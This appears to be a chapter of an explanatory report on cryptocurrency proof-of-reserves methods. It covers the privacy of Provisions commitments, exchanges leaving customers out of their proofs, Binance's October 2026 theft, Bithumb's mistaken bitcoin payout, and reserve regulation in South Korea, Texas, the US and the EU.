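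Provisions, the system that Dagher and colleagues proposed in 2015, hides the assets as well. It relies on commitments that anyone can add together without opening them. To commit to a balance x, the exchange computes g^x · h^r, where g and h are public constants and r is a secret random number. Multiplying Alice's commitment to 5 BTC by Bob's commitment to 3 BTC gives

(g^5 · h^r) × (g^3 · h^s) = g^8 · h^(r+s),

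which is a commitment to 8 BTC. The proof then has three parts:

- **Debts:** The exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance and lets the customer check her own. Anyone can multiply the commitments to get a commitment to the total.
- **Assets:** The exchange takes a large set of addresses from the blockchain and hides its own among them. It commits to the sum of the balances for which it knows the private keys, and proves that the sum is right without revealing which addresses it counted.
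- **Solvency:** The exchange combines the two totals into a commitment to their difference, and proves that the difference is zero. A small change to the method lets it prove a surplus instead.

The exchange must also prove that every balance is a small positive number. The exponents wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so a huge balance could otherwise act as a negative one.

Bitcoin exchanges had said they avoided cryptographic proofs because of the loss of privacy. Provisions removed that reason, but exchanges still didn't adopt it, which suggests that privacy was not the only obstacle. They do not seem to have publicly explained why, but the work of Dagher and colleagues suggests several reasons.

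One is security, because the exchange has to use its private keys to compute the proof, including keys it deliberately keeps offline. Dagher and colleagues acknowledged in their blog post that regular proofs would require careful procedures for accessing these keys. Signing a message also requires the key, but an exchange can do this once and keep publishing the same address.

Provisions also can't cover every address. It needs each address's public key, but many Bitcoin addresses are hashes that hide the key until the owner first spends from them, so Provisions excludes these addresses until then. It also excludes addresses that need signatures from several people, an arrangement that suits a company guarding billions of dollars. The proof for a large exchange could be nearly 20 GB, and the method would have needed adapting for each of the other blockchains on which exchanges now hold coins.

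After FTX collapsed, exchanges had less reason to hide their assets because they wanted to show customers large reserves. A list of addresses does this in a way that customers can understand, and it lets outsiders watch what happens to the coins afterwards. Anyone can also notice if two exchanges claim the same address on the same day, which Provisions can detect only with an extension.

### Omitted accounts

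None of these systems solves the problem of omitted customers, and *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that stronger privacy makes omissions harder for outsiders to detect. A journalist could look for missing names in a public customer list, but when the records are hidden, each customer has to check that her own is included.

If an exchange leaves out k accounts and each owner checks with probability p, the calculation from the previous section gives a detection chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.5%, the chance is about 39% for 100 accounts and 99% for 1,000. At the time of Hacken's assessment, Binance's proof contained 49,789 batches, with room for about 43 million accounts. Leaving out 1,000 average customers would barely reduce Binance's reported debts, but at that rate of checking it would almost certainly lead to a complaint.

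But a dishonest exchange would leave out the customers least likely to check. It knows who hasn't logged in for years, and some of those people have forgotten their accounts, lost their passwords or died. The formula still holds for these customers, but p is close to zero. If only one in 100,000 of them checks, the exchange can leave out 1,000 accounts with a 1% chance of detection, or 10,000 accounts with a chance below 10%. It can pick the largest dormant balances first.

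The exchange can also see who checks, because customers download their data from its website. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) describes how an exchange could exploit this. If the exchange takes a day to answer a request for a new proof, it can put a customer it had left out back into the tree before replying. Everyone who asks then gets a correct proof, even if the exchange has left out almost everyone else.

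One complaint may not be enough either. Customers forget about recent trades and misread old balances, so an exchange can blame a failed check on the customer. Jump Crypto modelled an exchange where 5% of customers are capable of checking and a fifth of those do so, or 1% of all customers. It then calculated how many accounts the exchange could misreport with a 90% chance of getting away with it:

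| | One complaint exposes the exchange | It takes 50 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange chooses accounts at random | 10 | 4,122 |
| The exchange can avoid 99% of likely checkers | 1,054 | 411,795 |

Jump Crypto's 1% is an assumption, and it does not claim that the most extreme case is realistic. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate. Binance and OKX could count the downloads, but neither gives a figure when describing its system.

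The share of customers who check their balances is probably low, judging by the work involved. OKX's customers have to copy a block of data into a text editor, save it with a particular file extension, download a program, put both files in the same folder, and run the program. *LPOR* proposes to make this easier by publishing a list of balances that customers can read and add up themselves, while auditors check that the list matches the exchange's Merkle tree.

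Ciattaglia and colleagues rated the omission of customers a "low" risk because they thought it unlikely in practice. Hacken's later summary, *Independent Security Analysis Report for Binance* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023), lists the risk as "accepted" and the two overflow bugs as "fixed". The "low" rating seems too lenient, since omitting customers requires neither clever mathematics nor a flaw in the code. Hacken proposed that a trusted third party confirm that the tree includes every customer. Obici expects frequent proofs to reduce the need for outside auditors. He is right about the arithmetic, which customers can now verify without an accountant, but Hacken's answer is more convincing for the completeness of the list.

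Jump Crypto suggests sending proofs to all customers automatically, so that the exchange can't tell who looks at them. It also suggests having undercover auditors open accounts like ordinary customers. This could work even for dormant accounts if auditors opened some accounts early and left them unused for years.

### Other gaps in a reserve proof

An exchange that includes every customer in its proof can still mislead them about its assets. A signature does not show who owns the coins or whether the exchange has pledged them to a lender, who could claim them if the exchange failed. Dagher and colleagues considered asking the exchange to gather all its coins in one address, reasoning that no lender would give up control of its own coins. But the exchange and the lender could split the key so that neither could move the coins alone.

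The circuit also covers only the debts in the customer table, so it leaves out loans, unpaid taxes and lawsuit damages. Binance states on its *Proof of Reserves* page that it has "zero debt in our capital structure" and keeps its corporate holdings on a separate ledger, but the proof doesn't test either claim. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* instead compares companies' coins with the balance sheets in public company registers, which list both assets and debts. This method requires companies to file reliable accounts.

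An old proof still passes every check even if the coins have left the exchange since the snapshot. More frequent proofs shorten the time a loss can stay hidden, and proving the debts now takes only a few hours. Proving the assets is slower if someone has to fetch keys from a vault each time. Even a daily proof would not oblige the exchange to pay anyone, which is why Dagher and colleagues thought some government regulation of exchanges made sense.

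## The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. Elliptic, a firm that traces crypto payments, called it almost certainly the largest known theft of any kind, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*. The previous record for a crypto theft was about $1.5 billion, taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

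By the time of the theft, Binance had published reserve reports for nearly four years, and its latest figures were from 28 October, the day before. It began publishing them in response to the FTX collapse, when customers feared that exchanges were hiding shortfalls. After the theft, the shortfall was public knowledge, and customers needed to know whether Binance could cover it.

### From the theft to the last withdrawals

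The stolen coins came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that an exchange can pay customers quickly. About $3.8 billion of the stolen funds was ether and $1.47 billion was bitcoin, according to Finance.ua's *Binance відновила 95% активів після інциденту безпеки*. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published early on 30 October, said the exchange had suspended deposits and withdrawals. Binance promised to cover all losses from company money and an emergency fund called SAFU, and to provide an updated proof of reserves "once the remediation is complete". Later that day it said it had set aside about $6.34 billion.

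Tether and Circle, which issue the dollar tokens USDT and USDC, can block their tokens at any address. Tether froze about $1.57 billion of the stolen funds, and Circle froze about $800 million. Binance said around $3 billion had been frozen or located, although Crypto Valley Journal points out that Binance elsewhere gave $2.54 billion as the verified figure. Binance does not automatically get frozen coins back, because some issuers release them only under a court order.

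Binance took a first snapshot on 31 October, when it had replaced about 90% of the stolen value, and another on 12 November, when it said it had replaced everything.

| | 31 October snapshot | 12 November snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin held, as a share of customer balances | 100.04% | 100.05% |
| USDT held, as a share of customer balances | 100.00% | 104.34% |
| Customers could check the proof from | 2 November | 14 November |
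| Withdrawals on the snapshot date | Suspended | Partly open |

News reports disagree about when customers could check these figures, mainly because Binance published each snapshot before it had finished the zero-knowledge proof. Business Today's *Binance says 10 major cryptocurrencies are 100% backed* reported that the first snapshot was on the website but the proof was not yet available. Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, estimated that generating the proof would take 40 to 50 hours, according to The Block's *Binance completes latest proof of reserves as it works to restore assets* (2026). Binance announced on 2 November that this proof was ready. It announced the second proof on 14 November, as Coin-Turk's *Binance rezerv kanıtı güncellemesini tamamladı* reported. Before those dates, customers could see Binance's addresses on the blockchain but couldn't check that the new total of debts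 included their own balances.

The reports also differ on how long Binance restricted withdrawals. Binance reopened them in stages, starting with bitcoin at 06:00 UTC on 1 November. The first stage covered 15 blockchain networks. On 27 November, Binance announced that it had "fully lifted" the suspension, according to The National's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026). So some customers waited two and a half days and others up to four weeks.

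Mathur checked Binance's status page that day and still found partial suspensions for ether, USDT, USDC and two other coins (*Binance says withdrawal freeze is lifted, weeks after $6.3 billion crypto heist*). Binance said a small number of networks were closed for maintenance. Both accounts can be right, because a token such as USDT exists on several blockchains and Binance can suspend withdrawals on one while the others stay open. Withdrawals failed again on 1 December because of a technical fault, which Binance fixed the same day, according to The News International's *Binance resolves major withdrawal issue and clears pending requests* (2026).

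### Solvency and security

An exchange is solvent if its assets cover its debts, and secure if nobody can move those assets without permission. The exchange from the earlier examples owes its four customers 16 BTC. Suppose it holds exactly 16 BTC on Wednesday and publishes a valid proof, then thieves take 6 BTC on Thursday. Wednesday's proof still passes every check, even though the exchange now has only 10 BTC to cover the 16 it owes.

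Binance's earlier reports covered only solvency. Even a signed message shows only that an exchange can use the key to an address, not who else could get the exchange to use it.

Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key in the October theft. The thieves got in through employees' computers and made Binance's systems send out the coins without the normal approvals. According to The National, Binance said that fake job interviews and an internal AI tool had contributed. If an accountant had asked Binance to sign a test message on 28 October, it could have done so, because it did control its keys.

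The theft supports the PCAOB staff's warning that reserve reports give no assurance about internal controls, since the rules on who may approve a payment are one such control.

After the theft, Binance gave customers much less evidence about its security than about its solvency. It published two new proofs of its balances within 16 days. But when it lifted the suspension on 27 November, Mathur wrote that it was still not entirely clear how the breach had happened or what controls had changed. Binance had promised a detailed technical account once it finished its investigation.

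Some of this difference is hard to avoid. A circuit can check that a column of numbers adds up, but not that an engineer won't fall for a fake job offer. An outside security firm could inspect the approval system and publish its conclusions, though it would have to leave out details that might help another attacker. Customers would rely on the firm's judgement, as they do on an auditor's.

Even a solvent and secure exchange may still prevent customers from withdrawing their money. On 31 October, Binance reported that it held all the bitcoin it owed, but no customer could withdraw any of it.

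### Where the replacement money came from

In the example, the exchange can return to 16 BTC by adding 6 BTC of its own or by borrowing 6 BTC from a hedge fund. Both produce the same snapshot, because the table of customer balances leaves out the loan. But after borrowing, the exchange holds 16 BTC and owes 22 BTC. If it fails, its customers may have to compete with the hedge fund for what is left.

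Binance said that it used SAFU, its corporate treasury and part of an insurance fund for futures trading, taking only what exceeded the level required by its own risk rules. SAFU held about $1 billion in bitcoin, according to Binance's website, so more than $5 billion had to come from the other two. A research note by The Block (2026) states that Binance needed no outside loan or new capital, but it cites no financial accounts. The snapshots can't show whether this is true because, as Coin-Turk reported, Binance said that its reserve reports cover the assets it holds for customers and not its whole balance sheet.

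The rise in USDT between the two snapshots shows how little they reveal about company money. On 31 October, Binance held almost exactly the USDT it owed, and twelve days later it held 4% more. The extra tokens could have come from the treasury, a lender or coins Binance had recovered, and the ratio would be the same in each case.

Earlier snapshots were also a poor guide to how large a loss Binance could absorb. In December 2024 it listed 46,896 BTC of its own on top of customers' coins, but in January 2025 it listed only 2,746 BTC. Across all coins, about $8 billion of company assets had left the report, according to Protos' *Binance moved $8 billion off its proof-of-reserves*. Binance denied selling them and called the change an adjustment in its treasury's accounting. A customer who relied on the January figure might have concluded that Binance could not survive a $6 billion theft, even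 though it had plenty of money elsewhere, if its account of the replacement money is right.

On 12 November, after the theft, Binance held 688,283 BTC against customer balances of 687,912, a surplus of 371 BTC. The theft was worth roughly 19,000 BTC at late-October prices. A second theft of that size would have cut its bitcoin reserves to about 97% of customer balances, and customers would again have depended on company money that the report does not show.

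### Bybit's theft in 2025

Bybit had faced a similar crisis 20 months earlier. Thieves compromised software from an outside supplier and took about $1.5 billion in ether from one of Bybit's cold wallets, which exchanges keep offline for safety. The FBI blamed both thefts on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

Unlike Binance, Bybit kept withdrawals open. It covered part of the gap with ether borrowed from other crypto firms. Three days after the theft, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said Bybit had closed the gap and would publish a new reserve report. The report then showed that customers' balances were covered again.

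Borrowing was a sensible response because Bybit needed a lot of ether quickly. But it made the problem with replacement funds real, because customers needed evidence beyond the reserve report that Bybit could repay its lenders.

Bybit's customers also had better evidence than a report during the crisis, because they could withdraw their coins. An exchange that pays out billions on demand shows that it has the money and is willing to return it. Binance had good reason to stop withdrawals while intruders might still be in its systems, but this left its customers more dependent on published figures.

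### Did the proof prevent a run?

The case for the proof is that quick public evidence can reassure customers and so help prevent a bank run. Customers who can't tell whether an exchange is solvent have good reason to leave before everyone else does. Binance produced some evidence within days, whereas a full audit would have taken far longer. The Block argued in a research note that company updates and public reserve data let customers verify their funds and helped rebuild trust.

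Binance paid out $4.65 billion and took in $1.01 billion between 06:00 and 15:30 UTC on 1 November, according to Financial Express' *What happened after Binance resumed withdrawals post $6.3 billion hack* (2026). The net outflow of $3.64 billion was 2.1% of its assets. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, wrote that most of the net outflow came in the first couple of hours and that "98% choose to stay!"

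Zhao measured the outflow in dollars, not customers, and subtracted new deposits. The $171 billion he compared it with dated from the day before the theft. More importantly, some customers could not withdraw their coins because Binance had not yet reopened the networks they were on, so those customers had not chosen to stay.

The timing also makes it hard to give the zero-knowledge proof much credit. Withdrawals had slowed by the afternoon of 1 November, and customers couldn't check the proof until the next day. Trading had started to recover even earlier. According to The Block's note, the money traders had on offer close to the market price in Binance's main bitcoin futures market fell from $113 million to $71 million in the hours after the theft, but was within 10% of its usual level by 31 October.

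The published snapshot may still have helped, since customers could see the claimed ratios on 31 October and look up the coins on the blockchain. But by then they had also heard that Binance had promised to cover all losses and that the token issuers had frozen more than a third of the stolen funds. The reopening itself probably reassured people too. Nobody can separate the snapshot's effect from that of these other events. Analysts at the financial firm StoneX praised the response as the fastest and best coordinated the industry had managed, and they credited the issuers and lending platforms along with Binance.

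The fall in Binance's net outflows, another figure often quoted in its favour, may not show that customers had calmed down. The data tracker DeFiLlama showed net outflows of $3.29 billion over 24 hours on 2 November, down from a peak of around $7 billion. The tracker follows coins leaving Binance's wallets, so the peak may include the theft itself.

The Block's research note credits three of Binance's own practices for the recovery, and it is unclear whether Binance commissioned it. The figures are useful, but some of the comparisons are generous to Binance. For example, the note contrasts Binance's reopening on 1 November with that of Bitget, an exchange that lost $388 million in September 2026 and took about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals. But Bitget restored all its assets in eight days, while Binance took four weeks.

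A fair objection is that the evidence came from the party under suspicion. As with Binance's earlier reports, outsiders could check the arithmetic but not whether the customer list was complete.

Binance also chose what to prove and when. Its reserve reports had covered 34 coins in early 2025, but the first snapshot covered ten. Most of the value Binance had not yet replaced was in other, less-traded coins. Yi He said that including more coins would make the proof slower to generate. That is a reasonable explanation in an emergency, but it meant that Binance showed customers the coins it had already replaced and left out most of those it hadn't.

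The choice of date mattered in the same way. A snapshot taken an hour after the theft would have shown the gap, and Binance had said from the start that it would publish new figures once it had repaired the damage. To its credit, it took the first snapshot before it had finished the repairs. But Binance could choose when to be checked, and customers could not demand an earlier date.

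## South Korea's five-minute balance checks and other reserve rules

On the evening of 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest crypto exchange, paid out promotional prizes totaling 620,000 won (about $450). The employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and Bithumb credited its customers with 620,000 BTC, worth about 60 trillion won.

Bithumb had far fewer coins than that. It reported holding 42,794 BTC at the end of September 2025, of which 42,619 belonged to customers and 175 to the company, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). The 249 winners' accounts now showed an average of 2,490 BTC each.

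Bithumb's ledger was wrong for a while, and customers could trade on it. The exchange had not secretly spent its customers' money, as FTX had, or let in thieves, as Binance had in October.

### How a ledger creates coins

An exchange settles trades between its customers in an ordinary database, not on the blockchain. An employee can enter any number in that database, whether or not the exchange holds the coins to back it.

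Suppose the exchange from the earlier examples, which both holds and owes 16 BTC, means to give Dave a prize of 200 won but credits him with 200 BTC. The ledger now adds up to 216 BTC, while the wallets still contain 16. If the exchange notices at once, it can delete the 200 BTC and nobody loses anything. But if Dave first sells 4 BTC to Bob, the exchange can delete only the remaining 196, because Bob paid real money and did nothing wrong. The exchange then owes 20 BTC and has 16, so it has to buy 4 BTC and try to get the money back from Dave.

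The same thing happened at Bithumb on a larger scale. Winners sold 1,788 BTC before the exchange stopped them, and the price on Bithumb fell from about 98 million won to 81 million. Bithumb deleted the unsold coins from its ledger and bought bitcoin on other exchanges to cover the rest. Based on the September figures, the bitcoin it held would have covered about 6.5% of customer balances at the height of the error, and about 96% after the deletion but before the purchases.

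Other customers also lost about 1 billion won. Some sold in panic, while others had automatic sell orders executed or bitcoin-backed loans liquidated by the exchange at the low price. Bithumb later paid users about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

### Why the existing checks missed it

Bithumb checked its ledger against its wallets, a process known as reconciliation, only once a day, so an error made just after one check could last almost 24 hours. South Korea's central bank found that Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the mistaken payment and another 20 to respond, according to 아시아경제's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. Bithumb's fraud detection system did not work properly, and the exchange found out only because an employee happened to look at a test account included in the event.

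The central bank saw the typing mistake as the immediate cause and the lack of internal controls as the deeper one. Bithumb's staff could pay out bitcoin without a supervisor's approval. 채 (2026) reported in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* that one person's approval was enough for such payments at four of the country's five main exchanges.

Bithumb had also published evidence that it could repay its customers. Its year-end audit report stated that it held 1.4% more crypto than its ledger showed. The figure may well have been correct, but it described one past moment, so it could not show that an employee would be able to add 620,000 BTC to the ledger a few weeks later. The public also saw little of the accountants' quarterly checks, because exchanges published only the ratio of holdings to ledger balances.

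A cryptographic proof would not have helped much either. If Bithumb had built a Merkle sum tree that evening, the root would have shown a total of more than 660,000 BTC and exposed the gap. Bithumb could have found the same gap by subtracting its actual holdings from its ledger total. Cryptography helps when outsiders suspect that an exchange is lying about its ledger, but Bithumb's problem was that it checked its own ledger too rarely.

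### The measures of April 2026

The Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator, met two days after the error and ordered inspections of all exchanges. It also planned to add two provisions to a pending law on digital assets, according to its *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). Outside experts would regularly review exchanges' holdings, and exchanges would be strictly liable for losses from computer system errors, so customers would not have to prove negligence.

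The inspectors found that three of the five main exchanges reconciled only once every 24 hours and that exchanges were not properly prepared to halt trading when they found a large gap. On 6 April, the regulator set out its response in the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The main measures were these:

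- Exchanges must compare their ledgers with their wallets every five minutes.
- A large mismatch must trigger an automatic halt, under criteria still to be set.
- Accounting firms must check the exchanges every month instead of every quarter.
- Exchanges must disclose the quantity of each token in their wallets and in their ledgers.
- Payments that staff enter by hand, such as rewards, must go through separate accounts. Software must block any payment that does not match the planned unit and quantity, and a third party must cross-check the entry.
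- Exchanges must review their compliance with internal controls every six months and report the result to the authorities.

With a five-minute check and an automatic halt, Bithumb would probably have stopped trading within a few minutes instead of 40, but some winners might still have sold coins in that time. The check on manual payments is more useful against this kind of error because it would have rejected the payment before any customer received it.

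Frequent reconciliation could also limit a theft. If coins leave the wallets without a matching ledger entry, the next check should show a shortfall. Thieves took most of the $6.3 billion from Binance within 20 minutes, so an automatic halt after five minutes might have saved much of it. This assumes that the intruders could not also alter the ledger or switch off the check.

Disclosure by token lets readers see a shortage of one coin that a single ratio for all tokens could hide. But they still have to trust the ledger total, because the measures give customers no way to confirm that it includes their own balances.

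The main difference from the proofs at Binance and OKX is that the Korean exchanges run the five-minute check on their own records, so it mainly catches honest mistakes. Financial News reported that some Bithumb customers worried that an insider could deliberately create coins in the ledger. Such an insider might also be able to tamper with the check. The Korean system relies on accountants, inspectors and penalties to guard against deliberate fraud.

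### Why five minutes is difficult

Customer balances and wallet holdings are hard to compare because both totals keep changing. When a customer withdraws 2 BTC, the exchange can deduct them from her balance at once, but the blockchain may take ten minutes or longer to confirm the transfer. Until then, the wallets seem to contain 2 BTC too many. The delay differs for each coin, and customers keep trading during the check. In *업비트만 웃고 나머진 비상…5분 잔고대조 의무화 후폭풍*, 채 quoted industry insiders who feared that rushed systems could fail or halt trading by mistake, especially on busy days.

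An exchange therefore has to tolerate small differences, and the FSC has to decide how large a difference should halt trading. If the limit were 5%, a mistaken payment of 620 BTC at Bithumb would not have halted trading, because it would have raised customer balances by only 1.5%, but with a limit of 0.1%, ordinary delays could halt trading several times a day.

The FSC chose five minutes after considering how long each step takes, how much load the computers can handle, and what exchanges already did. Upbit, the largest Korean exchange, had reconciled balances every five minutes since November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. The regulator therefore required every exchange to follow the best existing practice, which is a good way to avoid setting a rule that can't be met.

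### Did the exchanges meet the deadline?

The exchanges had until the end of May to build their systems, according to Chepkova (2026), in *South Korea Orders 5-Minute Reconciliation for Crypto Exchanges After $56B Bithumb Error*. Three of the five met the deadline. The dates come from supervisory data that a member of parliament obtained and 임 (2026), in *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*, published:

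| Exchange | Interval found by inspectors | Interval now | New system since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | November 2022 |
| Digital X (formerly Korbit) | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 March 2026 |
| Bithumb | 24 hours | 2 minutes | May 2026 |
| Coinone | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 1 June 2026 |
| Gopax | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 26 August 2026 |

Coinone was only a day late, but Gopax was nearly three months late. 경향신문's *가상자산거래소 장부점검 ‘24시간→5분마다’...빗썸 오지급 사태 후속조치* explained that the measures began as industry self-regulation, with the law to follow. All five exchanges had still complied by October, so pressure from a regulator can work quickly without a new statute.

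The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, visited Bithumb in July and confirmed that the new system was working. Bithumb also publishes its daily reconciliation results on its website. But earlier inspections evidently had not made Bithumb fix the weakness that led to the error. A member of parliament complained in October that the supervisors had looked at Bithumb about three times before the error, according to 전 (2026), in *[2026 국감\] 이찬진 금감원장 "FIU와 가상자산 새 감독 체계 마련*.

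정 reported in *빗썸, '유령코인' 악몽에 해킹까지…당국 제재·IPO 리스크 확산* that, at the end of October, the authorities still had not decided how to punish Bithumb. They could penalize it under an existing law protecting crypto customers because its holdings did not match its ledger. The new law on digital assets was still pending in November, partly because of a dispute over who may own exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Castro and Kim (2026) argued in *Pass the framework, test the restrictions* that this dispute should not delay the basic rules on customer assets, audits and cybersecurity.

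After the Binance theft, the FSC turned to security and asked exchanges to keep more coins offline (한, 2026, *잇단 해킹에 거래소 '초긴장'···가상자산 보관 체계 대전환 기로*). On 12 November, it decided to let exchanges block deposits and withdrawals as soon as they suspect a hack (채, 2026, *금융위, 해킹 의심 단계서 입출금 차단 허용…통지 받은 이용자는 출금잠금부터 요청해야*). It planned to do this with a "no-action letter", a regulator's promise not to penalise a firm for a particular step.

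### Texas and the pseudonymous list

Texas passed a law on exchange reserves in 2023, a few months after the FTX collapse. It applies to firms that hold a money transmission licence and have either more than 500 customers in the state or at least $10 million in customer funds. These firms may not mix customers' money with their own, use one customer's funds to secure another's transaction, or hold funds in a way that could prevent full withdrawal.

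The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1666* (2023) also requires these firms to let each customer see, at least every quarter, what the firm owes her and which of her assets it holds. An auditor must be able to see the same information for all customers at any time, with pseudonyms in place of names. Once a year, the firm must send the Department of Banking a statement of its debts to customers and evidence of the assets it holds for them. *Digital Asset Customer Protections Signed into Texas Law*, by the law firm Winstead, calls this a "proof-of-reserves" attestation and notes that an independent auditor must confirm the report.

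These rules come close to a proof of liabilities. Each customer checks her own entry, and the auditor adds up the whole list without learning the customers' names. But the rules lack a commitment that ties the two checks together. Alice might see 5 BTC in her quarterly statement while the auditor's list, where she appears as customer 4071, gives 3 BTC, and neither she nor the auditor would notice. If the exchange published the root of a Merkle tree of customer balances, Alice could check her entry against it and the auditor could recompute it from the full list, so both would know they were looking at the same records.

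Pseudonyms also protect privacy less well than a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor sees every balance and could recognise a customer who has publicly announced a deposit of an unusual size. This is probably acceptable if the auditor has a duty of confidentiality, but publishing the list of balances would put the exchange's customers at risk.

The Texas law does not require a cryptographic proof. It requires "evidence" of assets, and that clause does not name a method, so the annual report could include a signed message from the exchange's wallets, but the auditor would still have to confirm it. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to reporting and auditing requirements*, a later bill, proposed removing the auditor's access to the pseudonymous list. According to Texas Policy Research's *SB 1941*, a related bill would have an accounting firm confirm that assets match debts. Both bills move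 away from the feature most like a cryptographic proof and towards ordinary accounting.

### Stablecoins and the GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, covers companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. An issuer must hold at least one dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Every month, it must publish what its reserve contains and have a registered accounting firm examine the report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate, and they face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false one.

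The accountant gives an opinion on whether the report is correct, which Mazars did not do in its work for Binance. The law therefore addresses part of the criticism that US audit and securities officials made of reserve reports in 2023, but only for stablecoin issuers, not exchanges.

The act does not let an issuer replace the examination with a cryptographic proof, and such a proof would be of little use for stablecoins. An exchange's coins are visible on a blockchain, but its debts are hidden. With a stablecoin, anyone can count the tokens in circulation, which are the issuer's debts, but no blockchain shows who owns the bank deposits and Treasury bills in the reserve. A bank could sign a statement of the issuer's balance, and the issuer could then prove facts about that statement. But if the issuer has to publish its reserves anyway, it has little reason to hide the figures.

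### Segregation and custody in the EU

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers exchanges and issuers. A firm that holds coins for customers must keep them separate from its own, both on the blockchain and in its books, and may not use them for its own account. It must keep a register of each customer's holdings and send each customer a statement at least every three months. If customers lose coins through an incident the firm is responsible for, it must compensate them up to the coins' market value.

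MiCA has stricter rules for "asset-referenced tokens", which follow the value of several currencies or other assets. Their issuers must publish the size and make-up of the reserve at least monthly and have it independently audited every six months. Publishing a Merkle proof does not exempt an exchange from any of these duties.

Since 1 July 2026, firms have needed full authorisation under MiCA to serve customers anywhere in the EU (Gibson Dunn, *Digital Assets Recent Updates*, 2026). This gives the rules more force than a voluntary reserve report. Crypto.com could stop publishing reports and keep trading, but a firm without authorisation has to wind down its EU business.

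Segregation also helps settle whether customers or lenders have first claim to the coins if an exchange fails, which no proof of reserves can do.

### The stalled CLARITY Act

The United States still has no comparable federal law for exchanges. The CLARITY Act would create one and divide responsibility between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets. The House passed a version in July 2025 by 294–134. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49–50 on whether to take up the bill, which needed 60 votes to proceed.

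The July text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* has separate sections on registering exchanges, registering "qualified digital asset custodians" and protecting customers' property in bankruptcy. Galaxy's *CLARITY’s Combined Text Is Here. Now It Needs Votes* lists segregation of customer assets, examinations and cybersecurity among the duties of firms that register with the CFTC. These safeguards are familiar from traditional finance and rely on approved custodians to hold the assets and officials to inspect the firm, so a cryptographic proof could at most supplement them.

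In December 2026, the bill was stalled, but two House Democrats said they saw a way to revive it in 2027, when their party takes control of both chambers, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reported that Andy Barr, a Republican senator-elect, wanted the SEC and the CFTC to model their own rules on the bill in the meantime.

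### Did regulators adopt the aim without the technique?

These rules all seek to ensure that customers can get their assets back, but they rely on different people to check:

| Rule | Applies to | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's 2026 measures | Exchanges | The exchange every five minutes, accountants every month |
| Texas, HB 1666 | Larger licensed exchanges and custodians | Customers every quarter, an auditor every year |
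| GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers | An accounting firm every month |
| MiCA | Exchanges, custodians and issuers | Customers every quarter, supervisors; auditors every six months for some tokens |
| CLARITY Act (not passed) | Exchanges, brokers and custodians | Federal inspectors |

None of the four sets of rules in force or already enacted requires a Merkle tree or a zero-knowledge proof, so regulators left out the privacy technique used in proof of reserves. They didn't need to get its aim from Greg Maxwell's Merkle-tree proposal, because stockbrokers and banks had to keep customers' assets separate and submit to audits long before Bitcoin existed.

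Dubai is a plausible counterexample. Its Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority requires licensed firms to hold reserves that fully match what they owe customers and to have an independent auditor check them. This rule has the same aim as a proof of reserves, but the auditor can work from ordinary records, so Dubai does not clearly contradict the claim about technique.

US Senators Thom Tillis and John Hickenlooper named a bill after proof of reserves, the *Proving Reserves Of Others' Funds Act*, or PROOF Act. It would impose requirements on exchanges, but a bill shows only that some lawmakers like the idea. The Texas list of pseudonyms is the better counterexample because it made privacy part of a binding reserve rule, though without any cryptography.

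Regulators have a good reason not to use zero-knowledge proofs. A supervisor can usually demand the customer list and must legally keep it confidential, so hiding the balances from her would make her job harder. She can also ask about bank loans, approval rules and customers missing from the list, none of which the proof's circuit covers.

The technique is more useful to the public, who have no right to see the list. South Korea's customers will learn how many bitcoin an exchange says it owes, but they must trust the accountants' assurance that the figure is complete. A monthly Merkle proof would also let them check their own balances. The systems at OKX and Backpack show that this would cost little, and regulators could require it while keeping all their other powers.

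## Google Wallet's zero-knowledge proof of age

A proof of age has a more reliable input than a proof of reserves, because a motor vehicle office has already checked and signed the holder's birth date. The hard part is using that signature on many websites without making the holder traceable across them. Google addresses this with Longfellow, a proof system that hides the whole licence, including the signature.

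### What an ordinary mobile licence gives away

Mobile driving licences follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5. When a state issues one to Maria, it does the following:

1. It writes a separate record for each field, such as her name, her address, her birth date and "over 18: yes".
2. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result.
3. It puts the hashes into one list, together with the licence's start and expiry dates and a public key. The secure chip in Maria's phone holds the matching private key.
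4. It signs the list.

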